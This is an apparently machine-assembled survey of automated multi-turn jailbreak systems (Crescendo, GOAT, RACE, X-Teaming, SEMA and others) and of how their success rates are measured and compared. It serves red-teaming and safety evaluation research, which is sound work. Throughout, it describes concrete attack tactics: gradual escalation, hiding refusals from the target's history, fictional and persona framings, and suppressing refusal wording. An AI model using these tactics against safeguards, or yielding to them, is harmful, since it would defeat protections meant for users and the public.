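# Automated Attacker Models for Multi-Turn Jailbreaking and Red Teaming

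## What is an automated multi-turn attacker, and how is its success counted?

An automated multi-turn attacker is software that uses one language model to converse with another and try to get it to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. Published examples include Chain of Attack, GOAT, RACE and X-Teaming. Researchers build these systems for red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail so that its developers can fix the failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose definition *STAR* (2024) adopts, calls red teaming "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what it should refuse.

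People did this testing by hand before they automated it, and they still do. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argued that manual testing is too small in scale to cover the range of situations a model might encounter. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) criticized most automated methods of the time for searching for one perfect prompt, whereas ordinary users try several phrasings and tricks within a single chat.

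### Why a conversation gives an attacker more room

A single-message attack puts the whole harmful request in one place, where the target model (the model under test) or a filter in front of it can detect it. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker can spread the intent across several turns, each made up of one attacker message and the target's reply. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes messages that look fairly benign individually and become harmful only in combination.

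The target's replies also matter, because a language model conditions each answer on everything earlier in the conversation, including its own words. According to *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), early turns can set up an innocent framing, and by the time the request becomes specific, the target may already have produced material that makes a refusal less likely.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, measured this on Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023. They took a three-question conversation that ended with the model writing a paragraph containing a swear word, and tested what happened when they left questions out. They estimated compliance by the probability that the reply began with "Sure" rather than "I", which is how that model's refusals usually start. The second question succeeded about 36% of the time on its own and 99.99%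 of the time after the first question. The third succeeded 17.3% of the time without the first question and 99.9% with it. When they reworded the last question to name the swear word instead of referring to the model's earlier text, success fell below 1%. Leaving questions out isolates the effect of the conversation history well, because the final request stays the same while the history changes. However, this is one example on one old model, and profanity is much milder than the harms that worry people most.

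In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, conversations succeeded more often than single adversarial messages for the same harmful intents. However, a separate tool wrote the single messages, so the gap may partly reflect differences in how the attacks were generated. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* also cites work that compressed multi-turn attacks into single prompts, which suggests that a single prompt can achieve some of what a conversation does.

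### The loop and its five parts

The usual set-up has an attacker model that writes the adversarial messages, a target model that replies, and a judge, which is a model or classifier that decides whether a reply counts as harmful. The setting is black-box, meaning that the attacker sees only the target's replies, not its weights or probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' description of the loop, *x* is the harmful request and H(t−1) is the conversation before turn *t*. The attacker sends a message q(t), and the target model M returns a reply r(t) = M(q(t) | H(t−1)), where the bar means "given". The judge compares the reply with the request and returns a signal e(t) = E(r(t), x), which may be a yes or no, a flag for refusal, or a score. The software then picks the next action, and the loop repeats until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out. The budget is the number of turns, retries,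 plans and conversations that the attacker may use on each request.

Zhang and colleagues divide any such attack into five parts, including strategy, message generation, refinement and flow control. The strategy is the general approach, such as a framing, a persona or a sequence of topics, and is chosen before any message is sent. It may be the same for every request, or a model may invent a new one each time. Message generation turns the strategy into text. Some systems write all the messages in advance ("offline") and send them regardless of the target's replies, while others write each message after reading the last reply ("online"). Refinement rewrites a message that has failed, without changing the strategy. Flow control decides whether to advance to the next turn, retry the current one, return to an earlier point or stop, and so determines how the budget is used. Even a system that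 writes excellent messages can waste its budget by continuing a conversation that is making no progress.

The fifth part is evaluation, in which a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge's signal often also steers refinement and flow control during the attack. When the same judge steers and scores an attack, the attacker can end up exploiting the judge's mistakes, so Mazeika and colleagues recommend scoring with a classifier that played no part in the attack. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and replies, and its results show that such mistakes are not rare. A string-matching rule agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best judge, Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time.

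### From test questions to conversations

Early systems had only some of these parts. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. The model wrote half a million questions from a one-line prompt with no examples, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning, with the classifier supplying the reward, raised the rate above 40%. It also made the questions less varied, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible" because training had settled on one line of questioning that worked.

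Perez and colleagues also ran 4,000 whole dialogues for each method, with up to eight messages a side. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, and one offensive reply made the next more likely. But the attacker had only a general instruction to provoke, with no particular request to pursue, and the classifier did not steer it from one message to the next.

A year later, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which made the judge part of the attack loop. PAIR starts from a specific harmful request. The attacker writes a candidate prompt, the target replies, and the judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and score and writes a new version. The attacker keeps the full record of its attempts, but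 the target receives each prompt with no history, so the exchange is multi-turn only for the attacker.

PAIR ran 30 of these streams in parallel, each with at most three tries, so it sent at most 90 queries per request. It succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna 13B, 48% to GPT-4, 4% to Llama 2 and 0% to Claude 2. Successes came most often on the first or second try of a stream, and later tries added less, so the 30 fresh starts may have contributed as much to the success rate as the refinement. Chao and colleagues listed multi-turn conversation as future work.

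Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich and colleagues published in 2024, opens with a harmless question near the topic and escalates in small steps, each building on what the target has just written. The team first ran the attack by hand and then automated it, using GPT-4 to write the messages and judge the replies. When the target refuses, the tool deletes the refused message from the target's history, so the target's context holds no trace of the refusal. The tool keeps the message in the attacker's own notes, marked as refused, and tries another wording, at most ten times. Each conversation ran for up to ten rounds, and each task got ten independent conversations.

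Crescendo uses only one tactic, though, and Zhang and colleagues describe its strategy as fixed. Human testers change technique when one fails, and Pavlova and colleagues knew of no published automated method that could do this over an extended conversation. GOAT so gives its attacker several techniques to choose from, and X-Teaming uses several agents to plan and revise the attack.

### The lists of requests

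A success rate depends on the list of requests used to measure it, and three lists recur in this literature. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced the oldest, AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful behaviors written as instructions. The PAIR researchers selected a subset of 50, which Russinovich and colleagues used to compare Crescendo with other attacks.

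HarmBench is larger and more varied, with 510 behaviors, of which 400 are text and 110 involve an image. Of the text behaviors, 200 are standard requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 100 come with a passage of context. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of the 510 for developing methods and 410 for testing them. Researchers studying multi-turn attacks have often used a subset of 159 standard behaviors, so a score "on HarmBench" can cover less than a third of its behaviors.

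JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviors, ten in each of ten categories, and pairs each with a benign request on the same topic to catch models that refuse anything that sounds suspicious. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of the harmful behaviors themselves and took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. Because the lists overlap, good results on two of them are not fully independent evidence. The lists are also short, so a single request in the AdvBench subset changes the success rate by two percentage points.

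### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested harmful requests for which the judge finds at least one success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that this name is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, whereas the rate is a share of goals reached. Definitions also vary. Mazeika and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of test cases that elicit the behavior, while Russinovich and colleagues report both the share of all trials that succeeded and the share of tasks with at least one success in ten trials.

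ASR@k is the share of requests for which the attacker succeeds in at least one of *k* separate conversations. Pavlova and colleagues count a conversation as a success if it contains any unsafe reply.

Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of success in each conversation about a given request, independently of the others. If it gets ten conversations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. In general, with *k* conversations and a success probability *p* for each, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Allowing more conversations per request therefore raises the attacker's score without making the attacker any better.

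The formula applies only when the tries are independent, as fresh conversations with the same settings are. Turns within one conversation are not independent because each builds on the ones before, so ten turns don't count as ten tries. Conversations are also not independent if the attacker carries over lessons from earlier failures.

It also applies to one request at a time, and a benchmark contains many, some much harder than others. The table shows the calculation for three hypothetical benchmarks, each with an ASR@1 of 30%.

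| Conversations per request | Every request succeeds 30% of the time | Half succeed 55% of the time, half 5% | 30% of requests always succeed, 70% never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% | 30% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 96% | 30% |

Attacks on easy requests succeed within the first few tries, so further tries on them add nothing, while the hard ones keep failing. The chance that all k tries fail, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of *p*, so for a given average *p*, ASR@k is highest when all requests are equally difficult, and any variation lowers it. When Russinovich and colleagues ran PAIR ten times per task against GPT-4, 40% of trials succeeded. If all 50 tasks had been equally hard, we would expect at least one success on over 99% of them, but PAIR succeeded on 76%.

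Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied how the chance of failure falls as an attacker makes more tries. They used data from an attack that sends many altered versions of a single prompt, on 159 HarmBench requests. For each request, the chance that every try had failed shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the requests, it shrank only as a power law, roughly as k^(−b) for a constant *b*. They proved that this happens when enough requests have success probabilities very close to zero, specifically when the density of those probabilities near zero behaves like p^(b−1). For a single request with *p* = 0.3, two more tries halve the remaining chance of failure, whereas for a set with *b* = 0.5, halving the average chance of failure takes four times as many tries in total. Llama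 3 8B was the exception among the models they examined. Every request succeeded against it within the budget, so there were too few very hard requests to slow the average, and its failure rate fell faster than a power law.

Calculating ASR@10 from ASR@1 therefore requires knowing how difficulty varies across the list, and that variation can change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues observed this in two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful prompts. They varied the sampling settings, which control how random a model's output is, and drew 49 replies to each prompt at every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where output is most random. The rate for at least one success in 49 replies rose with randomness, because many prompts that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

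## How do the four systems decide what to say next?

An attacker that reads the target's replies needs a way to tell whether the conversation is making progress. Chain of Attack measures how close each reply is in meaning to the harmful request. GOAT has the attacker model judge this itself. RACE tries to predict which message will help, then watches for refusals. X-Teaming uses another model to grade every reply. The table compares the four systems on the five parts of an attack.

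| Part | Chain of Attack | GOAT | RACE | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Fixed: approach the request gradually | Chosen each turn from seven techniques | Fixed: turn the request into a reasoning task | New plans for every request |
| Message generation | Drafted in advance, then revised | Written after each reply | Best of a batch, written after each reply | Written after each reply, following a plan |
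| Refinement | Rewrite when similarity fails to rise | None | Rehearsal before sending, diagnosis after a refusal | Rewrite when the score falls |
| Flow control | Advance, rewrite or go back | Advance until the turn limit | Advance or stay | Advance, retry or extend the plan |
| Evaluation during the attack | Similarity, plus a yes/no judge | The attacker's own notes | Checks for refusal and success | Score from 1 to 5 |

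### Chain of Attack: similarity to the request

*Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that in a successful multi-turn attack, the target's replies get closer in meaning to the harmful request with every turn. The paper plots this similarity for 12 examples from hand-written attack conversations, and it generally rises. This is weak evidence for the assumption, because people who write an escalating conversation by hand will tend to produce escalating replies, and it doesn't show that an attack has to work this way.

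A language model first drafts several "seed chains", each a series of questions that starts with safe questions and moves toward the request. The system picks the most suitable chain and sends its questions one at a time. After each reply, it uses SimCSE to compute similarity. SimCSE is a model that represents texts as vectors, giving similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

The next move depends on three similarities. As before, *x* is the harmful request, q(t) the message at turn *t*, H(t−1) the conversation before it and M the target:

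- S(t) = sim(x, M(q(t) | H(t−1))), the similarity between the request and the latest reply.
- S′(t) = sim(x, M(q(t))), the same measure when the target receives the message with no conversation history.
- S(t−1) = sim(x, M(q(t−1) | H(t−2))), the similarity for the previous turn's reply.

If S(t) is higher than both S(t−1) and S′(t), the attacker advances, because the reply came closer to the request and the history helped. If S(t) is below S(t−1) but S′(t) is above it, the attacker goes back a turn. In that case the message would have made progress on its own, so the earlier conversation seems to be the problem. In all other cases, the attacker rewrites the current message. Some made-up numbers show how this works:

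| S(t−1) | S(t) | S′(t) | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Advance |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Go back |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Rewrite |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Rewrite |

In the last row, the reply came closer to the request, but the attacker doesn't accept the message because it would have done better without the history. Computing S′(t) requires querying the target a second time for every message.

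The attacker model rewrites each message using the previous message, the target's reply and an evaluation of that reply. A separate judge model, GPT-3.5 Turbo in the experiments, labels a reply "yes" if it is unsafe and addresses the request, and "no" otherwise. The attack stops at the first "yes" or after 20 iterations, and each conversation has at most five turns.

Similarity takes little compute to calculate, and Yang and colleagues note that a refusal may lower it. But it measures topic rather than harm, so a long warning about some danger could be closer in meaning to the request than a useful answer to a preparatory question. The rule also prevents detours, since the attacker has to rewrite any message that temporarily moves the conversation away from the request, even if that message would have helped two turns later.

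### GOAT: the attacker's own notes

GOAT, which researchers at Meta published in October 2024, has no similarity measure and cannot retry or backtrack. Its attacker is a "helpful-only" model, trained to help with any request whether or not the result is safe, because an ordinary chat model might refuse to write adversarial messages. The attacker had no specific training in red teaming, so Pavlova and colleagues included the names and definitions of seven techniques in its instructions, along with example conversations. Testers can add a technique by describing it in plain language, without retraining the model.

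The techniques fall into three families. Some manipulate how the target's reply begins, for instance by discouraging the usual wording of a refusal. Others, which Pavlova and colleagues call safe response distractors, ask for acceptable material alongside the harmful material so that the message looks compliant. The rest use fictional scenarios, with a hypothetical setting or an assumed persona, to make the request seem less serious. The attacker can combine techniques or switch between them at any turn.

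Each turn, the attacker writes four things in a fixed order:

1. An observation about the target's last reply.
2. A thought about how far the conversation has moved toward the objective.
3. A strategy, which says what technique to use next and why.
4. The reply, which is the only part that the target sees.

A language model generates text in order, so the reply can draw on the analysis only if the analysis comes first. The attacker's earlier notes also stay in its context.

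GOAT needs no judge during the conversation because the attacker's observation and thought replace the judge's score that other systems use. A judge reads the replies only after the conversation ends. Pavlova and colleagues say this takes a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo. It also keeps the final judge's mistakes from influencing the attack. However, nothing corrects the attacker if it misreads a reply, and the published algorithm runs to the turn limit (five in the experiments) even if the target complies on the second turn.

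Unlike Crescendo, GOAT also keeps refusals in the target's history, so its attacker has to recover within the same conversation. In its successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker overwhelmingly opened with a hypothetical scenario, but by the last turn it used the techniques more evenly, so it seems to change approach as a conversation develops. The design depends heavily on the attacker's ability to reason and follow instructions, and Pavlova and colleagues report that some models responded to the description of a technique instead of applying it.

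### RACE: prediction and rehearsal

Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced RACE in *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*. RACE turns the harmful request into a reasoning task that looks legitimate, but a full solution would contain the harmful material. They tried mathematical, common-sense, symbolic and causal reasoning tasks. One copy of a model, the "shadow model", writes the messages, and another copy of the same model, the "victim model", answers them.

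A state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them, controls the conversation. If the victim produces the harmful material, the machine moves to a success state and stops. If the victim doesn't but the turn otherwise succeeds, the machine moves to the next state. If the turn fails, for example because the victim refuses, the machine stays in its current state. If the conversation exceeds its turn limit, three by default, the machine moves to a failure state.

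Within each state, the shadow model writes a batch of candidate messages, and RACE picks the one with the highest "information gain". In information theory, this is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If r* is the response to the original harmful request, C is the conversation so far and *q* is a candidate message, the gain is

IG(C, q) = U(r* | C) − U(r* | C, q).

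Here U is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one outcome is certain and large when many outcomes are about equally likely. A good message in this sense leaves less doubt about what the full response would contain.

Calculating this would require the probability of every possible response, which isn't practical. Ying and colleagues instead have the shadow model score each candidate from 0 to 9 on its relevance to the request and on how much new information it would bring out, then multiply the two scores. A candidate scoring 8 and 2 gets 16 and loses to one scoring 5 and 5, which gets 25. Multiplying is a sensible way to reject messages that are on topic but repetitive, or new but irrelevant, but the product isn't an entropy and has no fixed relationship to one. RACE also chooses the message before the victim has answered it, so the second score is a forecast. RACE always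 picks the highest-scoring message for the current turn, so it can't choose a weaker one to set up a later success, a limit that Ying and colleagues acknowledge.

The shadow model then tests the chosen message on a simulated victim, which is another copy of the same model. Ying and colleagues call this step self-play. A refusal scores 0 and any other reply scores 1, so the expected score is the probability of avoiding a refusal. The shadow model revises the message to raise that probability before sending it to the real victim. Since the copies share the same training, they should refuse similar messages. Self-play adds queries to the same model that the three-turn limit doesn't count. Its score also doesn't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, so only the relevance score in the earlier step keeps the message on topic.

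A message can pass the rehearsal and still fail, because a model's replies vary from one run to the next. When that happens, the shadow model uses the conversation, the failed message and the victim's response to diagnose the failure and write a new message. The state machine stays in the same state, so the attack can resume from there.

### X-Teaming: a grade for every reply

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang et al., 2025) divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. A planner writes the strategies, an attacker carries them out, a verifier grades the replies, and a prompt optimizer rewrites messages that moved the conversation away from the attack's goal.

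The planner, GPT-4o in the experiments, writes 50 plans for each request in five sets of ten. It receives earlier plans as input when writing later ones, which helps avoid repetition. Each plan has a persona, a context, a general approach and an outline of the conversation from a neutral opening to the harmful request. In the standard set-up, the software picks ten plans at random and runs each one in a separate conversation of up to seven turns. The attacker, Qwen2.5 32B, bases each message on the current step of the plan, the conversation so far and the verifier's scores.

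The verifier, also GPT-4o, scores each reply from 1 to 5. A 1 means the target refused or said something irrelevant, and a 5 means it fully complied, which ends the conversation as a success. The attacker moves to the next step of the plan unless the score has fallen since the previous step, in which case the prompt optimizer takes over.

The optimizer uses TextGrad, a method modeled on neural network training. In ordinary training, a gradient shows how to change each number in the network to reduce its error. TextGrad replaces the gradient with written criticism from a language model, which reads the message, the score and the verifier's reasons, and suggests how to improve the message. The optimizer revises the message, and the system tries the new version on the target. This repeats until the score is back to at least its previous level or the optimizer has used its four tries, each of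 which counts toward the seven turns. Only the best-scoring exchange for that step goes into the history that the attacker works from, and the conversation moves on even if that exchange still scores too low.

The optimizer acts only when the score falls. If the target refuses every message, it scores 1 each time, so the score never falls and the attacker works through the whole plan without the optimizer's help. If the plan runs out before the turns do, the planner reads the conversation and adds steps, keeping the same persona and context. Otherwise, the main protection against a bad plan is the nine other plans.

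X-Teaming's rule is less strict than Chain of Attack's because it lets the score stay level for a while. Its score is also closer to what testers want to measure, because the verifier grades compliance and not just topic. The drawback is that GPT-4o both steered the attack and was the main judge of the final results.

### SEMA: planning without reading replies

All four systems use the target's replies to choose what to do next. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an attacker that takes a harmful request and writes every message of the conversation at once. The software then sends the messages in order, whatever the target answers.

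They had two reasons for this. First, each extra turn multiplies the number of possible conversations, and an attacker that depends on replies has to search through combinations of its own messages and the target's answers. Second, a conversation can wander away from the harmful request, which is called "intent drift". If the target steers toward a safe version of the topic and the attacker follows, the target may answer everything without saying anything harmful.

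Feng and colleagues first taught the attacker to write complete plans in the right format, then trained it by reinforcement learning. For each request, the attacker wrote a group of plans, and the software ran them against a practice target, which was Llama 3.1 8B in the main experiment. GPT-4.1 mini then scored the target's final reply to each plan on how well it matched the request, how risky it was and how detailed it was. The reward was the match score multiplied by the average of the other two, so a completely off-topic reply received a reward of zero even if it was detailed.

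In a smaller experiment, removing the match score cut the average success rate from 67.5% to 50.4%. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, and its success rate fell to zero. RACE's rehearsal has the same kind of objective, so it needs a separate check on relevance.

The main result was an average success rate of 80.1% on AdvBench with a single attempt per request, across Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. The best earlier attack in the comparison, which used single messages, averaged 46.2%. The table shows the results Feng and colleagues got when they ran the multi-turn systems.

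| System | AdvBench, average of three targets | HarmBench, average of three targets | AdvBench, GPT-4.1 mini only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 80.1% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Crescendo | 39.9% | 40.9% | 48.5% |
| X-Teaming | 36.0% | 37.3% | 44.2% |
| GOAT | 22.6% | 18.9% | 31.9% |
| Chain of Attack | 11.7% | 16.4% | 13.1% |

SEMA trained on 80% of the AdvBench requests, so its HarmBench score is better evidence of how it handles new requests. Its lead shrank against a harder target, the open reasoning model GPT-oss-20B. Under the strictest judge, SEMA and Crescendo tied at 15.1% on HarmBench against this model, though SEMA led 36.0% to 21.2% on AdvBench.

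The comparison took away much of the adaptive systems' advantage, so these results don't show that reading replies is useless. Feng and colleagues let each adaptive system converse with one model, GPT-4.1 mini for most and GPT-4o for X-Teaming, and recorded the system's messages. They then replayed those messages against the targets in the table. Llama, for example, received a third message adapted to GPT-4.1 mini's second reply, though its own second reply may have been quite different. The last column is fairer to Crescendo, GOAT and Chain of Attack because the recording and the test used the same model, but even there the target wrote new replies and the attacker couldn't respond to them.

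GOAT was also at a disadvantage because Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as its attacker instead of a helpful-only model. Pavlova and colleagues had warned that the method depends on a model that complies when told to act as an attacker.

SEMA's training rewards came from a target's replies to a great many plans, so the attacker had learned what tends to work before the test began. The result shows that an attacker trained this way can reach high success rates on these models without adjusting to the conversation. It is much weaker evidence on whether an equally well-trained attacker would do better if it could also read the replies.

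There is some evidence that attacks work better when they adapt to the target's replies. Zhang and colleagues compared five attacks under common conditions and found that the two that wrote each message after reading the last reply, Crescendo and X-Teaming, were the strongest. They suggest that better use of replies may be the reason, though the attacks also differed in other ways. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found that one target may accept a message that another refuses, and that a refusal sets an attack back more on some targets than on others. Attacks on Qwen2.5 7B could recover from an early refusal, while those on GPT-oss-20B rarely did. An attacker with a fixed plan can't detect that a target is more cautious.

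Adapting doesn't always help. In initial experiments for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), ten adaptive turns did no better than independent repeats of the first turn. The most direct test of whether it does would be to show one trained attacker the replies in half of its conversations and hide them in the other half, with the same budget for both.

Feng and colleagues proposed future work on attackers that respond to the target in fewer turns. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) describes an attacker that reads each reply before writing its next message. The attacker also determines for itself when the target has complied and then ends the conversation, which no other attack in the paper's comparison does.

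## What do the reported success rates measure?

The table gives the main results reported for Chain of Attack (Yang et al.), GOAT (Pavlova et al.), RACE (Ying et al.) and X-Teaming (Rahman et al.), and the conditions under which they were obtained.

| System | Attacker | Requests | Budget per request | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | Vicuna 13B | 50 from AdvBench | 20 iterations, five turns per conversation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% on GPT-3.5 Turbo with feedback, 28% without |
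| GOAT | A helpful-only model | 100 from JailbreakBench | Ten conversations of five turns | Llama 3 70B | ASR@10 of 97% on Llama 3.1 8B and 88% on GPT-4 Turbo |
| RACE | The target model itself | 50 from AdvBench, 400 from HarmBench | Three turns, plus rehearsals | A language model | Average over six models of 91.3% on AdvBench and 66.7% on HarmBench |
| X-Teaming | Qwen2.5 32B, with plans by GPT-4o | 159 from HarmBench | Ten conversations of up to seven turns | GPT-4o | 94.3% on GPT-4o |
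| X-Teaming, larger budget | Same | Same | 50 conversations of up to ten turns | GPT-4o | 96.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

The last column isn't a ranking of the systems, because they differ in every other column too. For example, the larger X-Teaming budget allows up to 500 turns per request, ten times as many as GOAT's.

### Comparing results across papers

Chain of Attack's reported success rate on GPT-4o varies greatly with the test conditions. Ying and colleagues measured 54% on the AdvBench subset and 22.8% on HarmBench. Rahman and colleagues list 17.5% on HarmBench. In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues measured 92.5% on 159 HarmBench requests, using a newer attacker model and up to 50 exchanges per request.

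Two success rates reported on HarmBench may cover different requests. Rahman and colleagues compare X-Teaming's 94.3% on GPT-4o with the 82.8% reported in RACE's own paper. RACE's figure covers all 400 text behaviors, while X-Teaming's covers only standard requests.

Some of the published leads are also small. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, Chain of Attack beat PAIR 68% to 60%, a difference of four requests out of 50. RACE's closest competitor was Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which searches for a single effective prompt. On the AdvBench subset, RACE beat TAP 94% to 88% on GPT-4o, a difference of three requests. On HarmBench, RACE led by 23 percentage points on GPT-4o but by only 0.3 points on Gemma 2 9B.

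Comparisons within one paper keep more conditions fixed than comparisons across papers, but the number of tries can still differ. Without feedback, Chain of Attack sends its drafted questions unchanged, so the increase from 28% to 68% with feedback reflects both adapting the questions and having extra tries.

Rahman and colleagues measured the effect of the budget on a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training against multi-turn attacks. With the prompt optimizer off, X-Teaming's success rate rose from 70.7% with 10 plans to 97.6% with 40, and was no higher with 50. That 27-point gain is much larger than X-Teaming's ten-point lead over the best earlier multi-turn attack in the paper's GPT-4o comparison. With 10 plans, the rate rose from 19.5% with two turns to 92.7% with eight turns, then fell to 87.8% with ten turns. Allowing the optimizer one try per message raised the rate from 70.7% to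 92.7%. Two tries gave 97.6%, and three or four gave 90.2%.

The percentages in these tests are consistent with a set of 41 requests, the number of standard HarmBench behaviors left after the 159 used for testing. If so, each request is worth 2.4 percentage points, and the small declines with ten turns and with three or four optimizer tries may be due to chance.

The tests of RACE's parts have a similar problem. They used a subset of 50 AdvBench requests on three open models. Removing the step that picks the most promising message lowered the success rate by up to 14 percentage points. Removing the diagnosis of refusals lowered it by up to 12 points, and removing the rehearsal lowered it by up to 8, which is four requests out of 50.

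### Five attacks under the same conditions

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to separate the strength of an attack from the effects of its budget and judge. They ran Chain of Attack, X-Teaming, Crescendo, Foot-In-The-Door and ActorBreaker on the same 159 HarmBench requests, always with Qwen2.5 32B as the attacker. Foot-In-The-Door relies on small, gradually increasing commitments, and ActorBreaker builds conversations around people or things connected to the harmful topic.

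Zhang and colleagues ran each attack with two budgets, both limited to five turns. The generous one allowed 50 exchanges with the target, counting retries, and used settings close to those in the attack's original paper. The tight one allowed ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. They counted successes first with the attack's own judge and then only where three different judges all agreed. The table shows the results on GPT-4o.

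| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Tight budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Tight budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Chain of Attack falls from first in the first column to third in the last, while Crescendo, the oldest of the five, rises from fourth to first. The change is even larger on GPT-5. Under the original conditions, Chain of Attack got 81.1% and Crescendo came last with 24.1%. With the tight budget and three judges, X-Teaming led with 25.2%, while Crescendo got 18.3% and Chain of Attack got 11.3%. On both Llama 3 models, Crescendo came first under the stricter conditions and X-Teaming came second.

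ActorBreaker and X-Teaming scored much lower under the tight budget because they normally start again with a new plan when one fails. Crescendo scored five points higher on GPT-4o with fewer exchanges. A smaller budget is unlikely to help an attack, so the increase probably reflects variation between runs.

The choice of judge mattered most for Foot-In-The-Door, whose success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. When Zhang and colleagues applied each judge separately, Chain of Attack's judge counted fewer than half as many Foot-In-The-Door successes as Foot-In-The-Door's own judge did. They suggest that a judge designed for one attack may overfit to it.

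The three-judge results have two weaknesses. An attack with a lenient judge may stop at a reply that the other judges reject, when continuing could have produced a more harmful one. Its score then understates what it could do with a stricter judge. Also, all three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so their agreement does little to rule out mistakes that GPT-4o makes under any instructions.

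### Better messages or more plans?

Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of an attack matter most. They started from Crescendo and replaced one part at a time with the equivalent from another attack, with GPT-4o as the target and 20 exchanges per request. The method of writing messages made the largest difference, and Crescendo's was the best. The methods for rewriting failed messages and deciding when to retry had moderate effects.

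Some parts had to be simplified to make them interchangeable. Chain of Attack could no longer go back a turn, and X-Teaming's message writer got only one plan. A part that works well only with the rest of its original system would also look weak in this test. The ranking of parts is therefore better evidence about how to improve Crescendo than about multi-turn attacks in general.

A separate experiment tested whether an attacker needs many different plans. One version repeated Crescendo's fixed strategy, using random sampling to vary the messages. The other used X-Teaming's method, with a new plan for each run. Both followed X-Teaming's rules for rewriting and retrying. Each had 15 runs, and requests that succeeded were dropped from later runs. The Crescendo version reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while the X-Teaming version improved more slowly and ended at a similar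 level.

The plans did make the opening messages more varied. On GPT-4o, the average similarity between opening messages from different runs was 0.77 for X-Teaming and 0.81 for Crescendo (higher means more alike). Averaged over all turns, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.82. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversations with different openings may converge because they all lead to the same harmful request.

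Rahman and colleagues presented diversity as one of X-Teaming's main strengths. On their measure, where higher means more varied, its plans scored 0.702 and the messages it sent scored 0.466. An earlier attack scored 0.278 and 0.288 respectively. X-Teaming was more varied on both, but much of the variety in its plans didn't reach the conversations. For a tester who only wants a high success rate, repeating a good simple attack may work as well as elaborate planning. Varied plans could still help find different kinds of failure, which a success rate doesn't measure.

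### How far to trust the judges

GPT-4o steered X-Teaming's attacks and scored them. It was also the target in the 94.3% result, so it scored its own replies there. Rahman and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of two other classifiers. Averaged across the targets, it agreed with HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time and with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, 69.1%. They regard 84.5% as strong agreement and note that HarmBench's classifier agrees with people 93.2% of the time.

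However, when one judge counts almost everything as a success, most disagreements must be successes that the other judge rejects. If the average agreement held for the GPT-4o result, with one verdict per request, the success rate would have been between 79% and 90% under HarmBench's classifier and between 63% and 75% under Llama Guard 3.

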